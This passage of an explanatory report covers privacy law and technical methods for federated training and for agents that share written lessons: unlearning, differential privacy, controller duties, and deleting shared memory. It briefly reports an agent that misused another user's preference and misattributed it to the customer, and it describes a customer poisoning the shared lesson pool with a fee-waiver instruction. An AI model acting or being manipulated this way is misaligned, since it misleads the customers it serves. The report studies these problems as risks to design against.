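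Dividing the data can make retraining faster. SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers. After a deletion, the company retrains only the model for the affected part. In their tests, this was 4.6 times faster than complete retraining on a set of shopping records, but only about 1.4 times faster on a harder image task. The method suits a large federation better than a small one, because dividing the data leaves fewer phones in each part, and the noise needed for differential privacy harms a model more when fewer phones contribute to it.

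**Federated unlearning** aims to remove one participant's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. Subtracting Ana's updates isn't enough, because other phones computed their later updates from a model that hers had already changed. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, and two phones train it with equal weight. The value 10 fits Ana's data best, and 2 best fits the data of another customer, Ben. In each round, each phone computes an update that would move the number halfway to its best-fitting value, and the server averages the two updates.

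| | Ana's update | Ben's update | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both phones | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 2, both phones | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Round 1, Ben alone | – | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2, Ben alone | – | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the company discards Ana's updates after training and applies Ben's in full, the model's value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Retraining without her gives 1.5. The results differ because Ben's second update was negative only after Ana's update had moved the model past his preferred value.

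FedEraser, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes a participant's influence from a trained model by storing participants' past updates and recalibrating them with a little new training. In experiments with small models, it was about four times faster than retraining. But the server must keep individual updates, which are probably personal data and which secure aggregation is meant to hide from the server. A company using FedEraser would therefore have to give up some of the protection its customers get from secure aggregation to make deletion easier.

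It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that after unlearning with methods designed to keep the models useful, language models still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the models were then compressed to four bits per number, the share rose to 83%. Developers often compress models this way to fit them on phones, so the telecom company would have to test the version it distributes. Somebody who kept the July model could also compare it with the corrected one, and the differences might suggest what the company had removed.

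A company that trains its model with **differential privacy** can argue that there is nothing to delete. Differential privacy limits how much leaving out one person's data can change any result, which closely resembles the with-and-without comparison in the EDPB's draft. If the model would have been almost the same without Ana's data, the company can say that the model contains nothing meaningful about her.

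The argument is stronger when epsilon is smaller. The EDPB asks whether the data would change someone's belief about a person significantly enough that it could affect an action. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana's phone took part in the training. At an epsilon of 0.1, the model can raise that to at most 10.9%, a change few people would act on. Gboard's published guarantees have much larger epsilons, so most of them can't establish anonymity by the formula alone.

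Testing what a model repeats can fill part of the gap. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025, with an epsilon of 2. Google then prompted the model with the openings of passages from its training data and detected no memorisation of what followed. The model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of text rather than each person, and Google trained it centrally. This is encouraging evidence that a private language model can avoid repeating its training text, but a company that relied on it would still have to protect all of Ana's conversations together and test its own model.

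### Who is responsible when many parties train together

If one telecom company trains a model on its customers' phones, it decides the purpose and the method, so it is the controller of the training. The EDPS and the AEPD say that decentralisation doesn't exempt a provider from data protection law. A customer such as Ana doesn't become responsible for other customers' data just because her phone did some of the computing.

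A supplier that coordinates the training on the company's behalf is a processor, and the EDPB's draft assesses a processor's data from the controller's point of view. If Ana's update is personal data for the telecom company, it is also personal data for the supplier, even if the supplier doesn't know whose phone sent it. Inside Privacy calls this striking because the SRB case was about sharing data with a processor, although the court could not take that into account. The EDPB reasons that a company could otherwise escape its duties by outsourcing. If the supplier kept the model to improve its own products, it would be a controller for that use.

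Responsibility is harder to divide when several telecom companies train a model together. Each remains the controller of its own customers' records. If they jointly decide what the model is for and how to train it, they are probably joint controllers of the training, although none of them sees the others' data. The Court of Justice accepted that joint controllers need not all have access to the data in its 2018 ruling on Facebook fan pages, which the EDPB cites in the draft.

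Under Article 26, joint controllers have to agree who does what and tell people the essence of the arrangement. Ana can still exercise her rights against any of them. If she wrote to a company she had never dealt with, it would find no record of her, but it would have to make sure her own provider received the request. The group therefore needs a shared list of which companies' data went into each version of the model, and one member with authority to withdraw a version everywhere. If the training caused her harm, Article 82 would let her claim full compensation from any controller responsible for it, and the companies would settle their shares among themselves.

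A company that only uses the finished model has a narrower duty. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the company to assess whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. This assessment should be more thorough when the risks are greater and should consider whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. A telecom company that buys a support model trained on other firms' conversations should therefore ask for the anonymity tests as well as a contractual assurance.

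California has no general category of joint controllers. Each business is responsible for the information it collects, and the supplier's position depends on its contracts. A supplier that adds an update from Ana's telecom company to one from her bank may breach the ban on combining clients' personal information, unless each client deidentifies or aggregates its updates first. It is safer for each client to sum its own customers' updates and add the noise before the supplier receives anything.

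## Agents that learn from other users' interactions

Federated training changes a model's numerical weights, which people can't interpret by reading them. A company can also let its agents share written lessons. After Ana's April conversation, a language model might write "Offer a payment plan when illness caused the missed payment." An agent serving another customer can then retrieve the lesson and follow it. The company doesn't need access to the model's weights, and an employee can read and correct the lesson. Anyone with access to the lesson can also read anything it reveals about Ana.

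### Sharing procedures but not preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory system for organisations in which each user has a separate agent. A user's preferences, such as a wish for evening calls, stay in that user's own store. An "experience", a procedure for a type of task, can enter a pool that every agent searches. It specifies which preferences an agent should look up but is supposed to leave out their values, as in "Before scheduling a call, check {preferred time}."

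ShareMem writes experiences in two stages:

1. After an interaction, a language model compares it with up to five similar experiences in the same user's store. The model then adds, replaces or removes an experience, or changes nothing.
2. If the store changed, a second call to the model compares each change with up to five similar entries in the shared pool and decides separately how to edit the pool.

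The second stage therefore works from short edits instead of whole conversations. Hu and colleagues tested this on coding histories from three groups of 20 simulated users. The resulting pools had 40, 17 and 1 entries, compared with 67, 79 and 82 when the model wrote entries directly from the conversations. Building the smaller pools took about half as much text processing, and agents that used them scored better in all three groups.

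When an agent starts a task, the application ranks the user's own experiences together with the shared ones and gives the agent at most five. It prefers experiences from the same setting, such as the same website, and adds less closely related ones only if there is room. The agent gets preferences through a separate channel, which it can search again during the task. The application controls whose preferences that channel can reach, so the model can't retrieve another customer's, regardless of what anyone types. This is the strongest protection in the design, but it doesn't cover the shared experiences.

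The table compares ShareMem with the same system limited to each user's own memory. The ranges cover four language models.

| Test | What it measures | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Correct steps on recorded websites | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Completed delivery, shopping and travel tasks | 1.25 to 2.46, about 1.8 on average |
| MemoryCode | Code that follows the user's own rules | 0.16 to 2.91 |

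The gains are modest and depend on how much relevant experience the user's agent already has. In the main Mind2Web test, no user had any experience of the website. When Hu and colleagues redistributed the data so that users had relevant experience for about half the tasks, the gain for one model fell from 4.10 points to 1.30, and it disappeared when users had relevant experience for nearly all the tasks. Ana contacts her telecom company a few times a year, so her agent would have little experience of its own and more to gain from other users' interactions.

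The Mind2Web result is a less reliable guide for the company because the agents also received worked demonstrations. The gain therefore doesn't come from abstract lessons alone, and the company couldn't share Ana's transcript as a demonstration. The quality of the demonstrations also matters. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, some of which had failed, ShareMem's score fell by 5.90 points, compared with 1.53 for agents that used only local memory.

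Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' preferences, with labels showing whose they were. Average success on VitaBench was 0.17 to 3.20 points lower than ShareMem's across the four models, although wider access did slightly better on a few measures of consistency. One agent ordered a customer's milk tea hot because another user had ordered it that way, and attributed the choice to the customer's own history, even though the prompt had forbidden this. A model that audited the failed tasks confirmed such misuse in 235 of 6,809 cases, or 3.5%. On this evidence, a company loses very little performance by keeping preferences private.

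The privacy of the shared pool is much less certain. ShareMem prompts the model to replace names, dates, addresses and other personal values with placeholders, but the paper describes no independent check that the model has done so. Ana's illness is harder to remove than her name, because an agent needs it to know when the lesson applies. The audit of misused preferences covered only the version that deliberately exposed them. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether contributors' details leak into the pool, and they say real deployments should require consent and safeguards.

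### Why a server can't average lessons

Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, provide a framework for agents that learn from each other while their raw records stay put. In each round, a participant sends a "typed update" with a separate part for each component of its agent:

Δ = (Δ_policy, Δ_memory, Δ_tools, Δ_reward, Δ_knowledge)

Any part can be empty, and nothing else may leave the participant.

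| Part | What a telecom company might share | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Changes to the agent's model or prompt | Numbers or text |
| Memory | "Offer a payment plan when illness caused the missed payment." | Text |
| Tools | How often a billing search succeeds, and how to word it | Counts and text |
| Reward | A way to judge whether the agent handled a call well | Numbers or text |
| Structured knowledge | The steps for deferring a payment | Text or rules |

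The division is useful because the parts need different protection. Ordinary federated learning fills only the first part, with numbers that a server can average. Written lessons such as "Offer a plan after an illness" and "Offer a plan after a job loss" can't be averaged, so the coordinator has to group similar lessons, remove duplicates and merge the rest. A language model does this work, so the coordinator becomes an agent too.

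The simplest use of secure aggregation won't work here because a language model needs the readable text of the lessons to merge them. The company could run the model on attested servers to keep its staff from seeing individual lessons, but the merged text would still contain any personal details the model didn't remove.

Text also leaks more directly, because a readable lesson can contain Ana's record verbatim, whereas an attacker who obtains a numerical update must first invert it to recover her words. But readability helps the company too, because software or an employee can check a sentence for the word "hospital" before it leaves her phone, which they can't do with millions of numbers.

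### Systems that share summaries instead of transcripts

Two of the systems in the survey have undergone privacy tests. In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), each agent solves its own tasks, then summarises the reusable steps in its reasoning. A server distils these summaries into a library of general insights. Across everyday tasks and academic questions, agents with the library scored 11.9 points higher on average than agents working alone.

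The researchers then attacked the summaries, trying to reconstruct what the agents had originally received. The attack recovered no personally identifiable information, and its F1 score stayed below 0.25. F1 measures the overlap between two texts. It combines precision P, the share of the attacker's words that are correct, with recall R, the share of the original words recovered:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

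A low score doesn't prove that a summary is safe. Suppose the original is "Customer missed the March payment because she was in hospital" and the attacker writes "A woman went to hospital during March and paid late." These ten-word sentences share only "hospital" and "March", so P, R and F1 are all 0.2, even though the attacker has learned nearly everything that matters.

In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps a library of written procedures and uploads only proposed additions, edits and deletions. An agent on the server adapts useful changes to each participant's library. With three agents running the same model, sharing raised average task success from 37.4% to 45.8%.

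For the audit, a language model marked 1,123 sensitive details in the agents' original work. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared word for word in the text or if two other models agreed that the text revealed it.

| Text examined | Sensitive details revealed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of the work | 52.0% |
| Uploaded change to a procedure | 5.1% |
| Participant's library after the last round | 3.1% |
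| Merged change sent back to participants | 0.09% |
| Change from an unrelated task, as a control | 0.09% |

Telling the model to write general procedures evidently helps a great deal, since an ordinary summary revealed ten times as much as an uploaded change. But uploaded changes still revealed 5.1% of the details, or about 57, and the server receives these before merging. The figure for the final library is also less reassuring than the 0.09% for a single merged change.

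The benchmark contained no real personal data, so the researchers planted six invented items, such as names and an employee number, in nine records of the agents' work. None of these items appeared in the uploaded changes. As with the random codes in the deletion tests, this result is weak evidence that a model would leave out an illness. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is empirical and warn that it could give companies a false sense of security.

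A later system, *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a check before anything leaves the participant. One model removes private details from a proposed change, and another compares the result with a list of private values from the participant's data. With the first model, 81% of uploads passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 33% without it, and the other 19% went back for revision. The check may still miss private details that are worded differently from the list, such as "unwell in March" when the list contains "hospital".

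None of this mathematically limits what a lesson can reveal, though differential privacy could in principle. One method divides records into groups, has a model predict the next word from each group, and adds noise to the combined predictions. A word that only Ana's record supports would rarely appear. The method needs many records about the same situation and uses some of the privacy budget for every word it writes.

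Yang and colleagues surveyed work up to 29 September 2026 and found that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied differentially private text generation to agent memory. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) defines a guarantee for the messages an agent writes, and DP-MemView protects chosen attributes when an agent reads its memory, but neither is a method for writing a shared pool of lessons. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), adding noise to what an agent retrieves would involve a particularly sharp trade-off because agents depend on precise context.

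### Three versions of Ana's lesson

A company can test a lesson against the three criteria in the draft EU guidelines on anonymisation.

| Lesson | Singled out? | Linked? | Inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Valencia customer in hospital in March wanted evening calls, and her brother Luis paid in May. Offer a plan in such cases." | Yes, the combination probably fits only Ana | Yes, by anyone who knows about the hospital and Luis | Yes, that she fell behind with her bill |
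| "Offer a payment plan when a hospital stay in March caused the missed payment." | Only if hers was the only such case | Perhaps, by somebody who knows she was in hospital then | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| "Offer a payment plan when illness caused the missed payment." | No | No | No, it is a general rule |

Whether the second version identifies Ana depends on how many customers it fits. Suppose 2,000 customers miss a payment in March and 3% of them mention a hospital stay. The lesson fits 60 people. If it also names a town where 1% of customers live, the expected number falls to 0.6, so Ana may well be the only one. The model that writes the lesson can treat each extra detail as harmless because it has access to only one conversation, not to the number of other customers who share the detail.

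Even the third version can reveal Ana's identity through its timing. If it appears in the pool the morning after her call, an employee who handled the call can guess where it came from. Publishing lessons in monthly batches would hide the timing with little downside.

The third version also shows how the legal test differs from differential privacy. If the lesson came only from Ana's case, it would not be in the pool without her data, which breaks any useful differential privacy guarantee. Yet an ordinary reader could learn nothing meaningful about her from its wording, so it may well be legally anonymous.

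### Counting the people behind a lesson

Requiring a minimum number of contributors makes the second version safer and blocks the first. *Federated Agent Optimization* includes a similar rule, under which a participant shares a pattern only if enough items of its own evidence support it. But because the rule counts items rather than people, if the minimum is five and Ana contacts the company five times about one hospital stay, she meets it by herself.

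A telecom company should therefore count different customers, and do so for every detail in the lesson:

number of different customers whose records support the detail ≥ N

If N is 20, the company could keep "a hospital stay in March", which fits 60 customers, but would have to remove the town. It needs to count support for each detail as well as for the whole lesson, because 20 customers may support "offer a plan after an illness" and the merging model may then add Ana's circumstances as an example.

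A lesson can expose people even when it comes from many customers. Suppose 20 customers miss a payment because a local factory has stopped paying its staff. The lesson "Offer a plan to workers at the factory, who haven't received their wages" passes the test, but it exposes the finances of everybody who works there. Contributors may also not be independent. Ana and Luis could both call about the same hospital stay, and a fraudster could open 20 accounts. The company can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by counting households instead of accounts and ignoring new accounts.

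The rule also fails for rare cases. For example, three customers may have home dialysis machines that send readings to a hospital over their broadband connection. A lesson about not cutting off such lines could matter more than any other in the pool, but it will never have 20 contributors. Lowering N to three would make those customers easy to recognise. An employee could instead write an instruction covering all medical equipment, based on the company's legal duties and technical knowledge, so that agents get the guidance without learning it from the three customers.

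The company could extend this approach to common problems. The survey suggests evaluating agents by having a coordinator propose criteria and participants return only scores. A telecom company could similarly write 50 candidate lessons from its own policies and have each customer's phone select the one that would have helped most. Secure aggregation can add up these selections if each is sent as a number.

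Differential privacy also reduces accuracy very little here. If each customer has one vote, adding or removing Ana changes one total by one. At an epsilon of 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each total, which hardly matters when a lesson has 60 votes. The published lessons would contain no customer's words. However, customers can only confirm ideas that someone at the company has already had.

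### Who may read, write and approve lessons

Access control adds protection when a lesson isn't general enough to share with everyone. Until a new lesson passes the tests above, only people and agents already allowed to read Ana's record should see it. Once it passes, the company can still limit a lesson about illness and late payment to its billing agents, because technical support has no use for it. California's limits on combining clients' data also apply to personal information in a supplier's shared pools.

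Hu and colleagues point out that an agent may be permitted to read a lesson that is unsuitable for its situation. For example, a billing agent in Sacramento may be permitted to see a lesson from Valencia and still give bad advice by following it. Each lesson should therefore be labeled with where it applies.

Write access to the pool needs tighter control, because a lesson acts as an instruction to every agent that reads it. A customer who got the agent to save "Waive the fee for anyone who mentions an illness" could change how the company treats thousands of others. FederatedSkill assumes that all participants are honest and leaves malicious uploads to future work. In FedSkillGit, participants test each new version on their own tasks, and the server publishes it only if average results don't get worse. That test would catch many useless lessons but could miss a harmful one that rarely applies,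 so any lesson about money or health should also require an employee's approval.

### Withdrawing a lesson

When Ana asks for deletion in September, the company can erase her own store while her lesson stays in the shared pool. In ShareMem, removing a local experience doesn't automatically remove the shared one. The model that manages the pool compares the change with the pool's entries and selects an action. The prompt that Hu and colleagues publish allows it to remove an entry only if new evidence proves the entry wrong or unsafe, which Ana's deletion request doesn't do.

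Merging users' information into shared entries makes deletion harder. After the system had processed 20 users' histories, one of the coding groups had only a single shared entry. No row in that pool belongs to one user, so the company can't simply delete Ana's. The company can probably keep the entry legally if it is truly general, but if it mentions her hospital stay in a way that identifies her, the company must find that detail and remove it.

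**Provenance links** record which customers support each detail. FederatedSkill logs the source of every change to a library, and Lan and colleagues say their system can trace merged changes to the original proposals. Both trace a change to a participant, so a participating company with many customers also needs to link each proposal to the customers behind it, such as Ana. The list of links is sensitive too, since an entry connecting Ana's customer number to a lesson about illness reveals something about her health. The company should store the list apart from the pool and restrict access to it.

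If Ana asks for deletion, it makes more sense to remove her from the count of customers supporting each detail, and keep the details that still have enough support, than to delete every lesson she influenced. A detail supported by 60 customers would still have 59 and could stay, but one supported by 20 would drop to 19, below the minimum, and have to go. Deleting every lesson she influenced would be a rule most likely to destroy the lessons with the most contributors, which usually reveal the least about any one of them. If 1% of customers asked for deletion under that rule, only about 13% of lessons with 200 contributors would survive.

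An observer who knows about Ana's request might notice which lesson disappears afterward and infer that it came from her. Processing several requests together would hide the connection, provided that identifying details are removed without waiting for the next batch.

A withdrawn lesson can also return to the shared pool through another customer's data. Suppose an agent follows Ana's lesson while serving Ben, the call goes well, and the system saves that success as a new experience in Ben's store. The system may later add this experience to the pool as independent evidence for the lesson. To prevent this, the company must record which shared lessons were in the prompt during each call. It should not count a customer as a new contributor merely because an agent repeated the lesson to him.

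**Expiry** limits the damage when provenance is incomplete. The company could delete each lesson after six months unless enough new customers support it. This would remove forgotten details and obsolete advice, but seasonal lessons might expire before they were needed again. Expiry is only a fallback, because the company can't wait six months after Ana's request to delete a lesson that identifies her.

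**Rebuilding** is the most thorough option. The company discards the pool and creates a new one from the records of customers who haven't asked for deletion. In ShareMem's coding test, building memories from 60 user histories, counting the three groups separately, took 3.76 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 63,000 per user. At that rate, 100,000 customers would require roughly 6.3 billion tokens. If the company had kept the edits from the first stage, it would need to repeat only the second, at about 13,000 tokens per user, or 1.3 billion in total.

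Rebuilding also conflicts with short retention periods, because a company that deletes transcripts after a few months can't use them to rebuild older lessons. Keeping the transcripts for that purpose would undermine data minimisation. Storing only the edits is a reasonable compromise, but the edits may contain personal data too. The model could word the lessons differently when it rebuilds them, so the company would have to test them again.

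| Option | When Ana's detail disappears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything that depends on her | At once | Loses many harmless lessons |
| Recount the contributors | At once, or with the next batch | A sensitive list of who supports what |
| Let lessons expire | Within the chosen period | Loses seasonal and rarely used lessons |
| Rebuild the pool | At the next rebuild | Computing, testing and keeping source material |
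| Return to an earlier version | At once | Loses later improvements from other customers |

The last step is to withdraw the copies. ShareMem's agents search a common pool for each task, so a deletion takes effect at the next search. FederatedSkill rewrites lessons for each participant's own library, so Ana's detail may remain there in different words. If the agents run on customers' phones, a central pool creates another privacy problem, because each search reveals to the company what a customer is asking about. Yao and colleagues produced libraries of only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens for everyday tasks, small enough for a phone to download whole. The app could replace its copy every day and stop using any copy that is out of date, so a withdrawn lesson would stop influencing agents within a day, even on a phone that had been offline.
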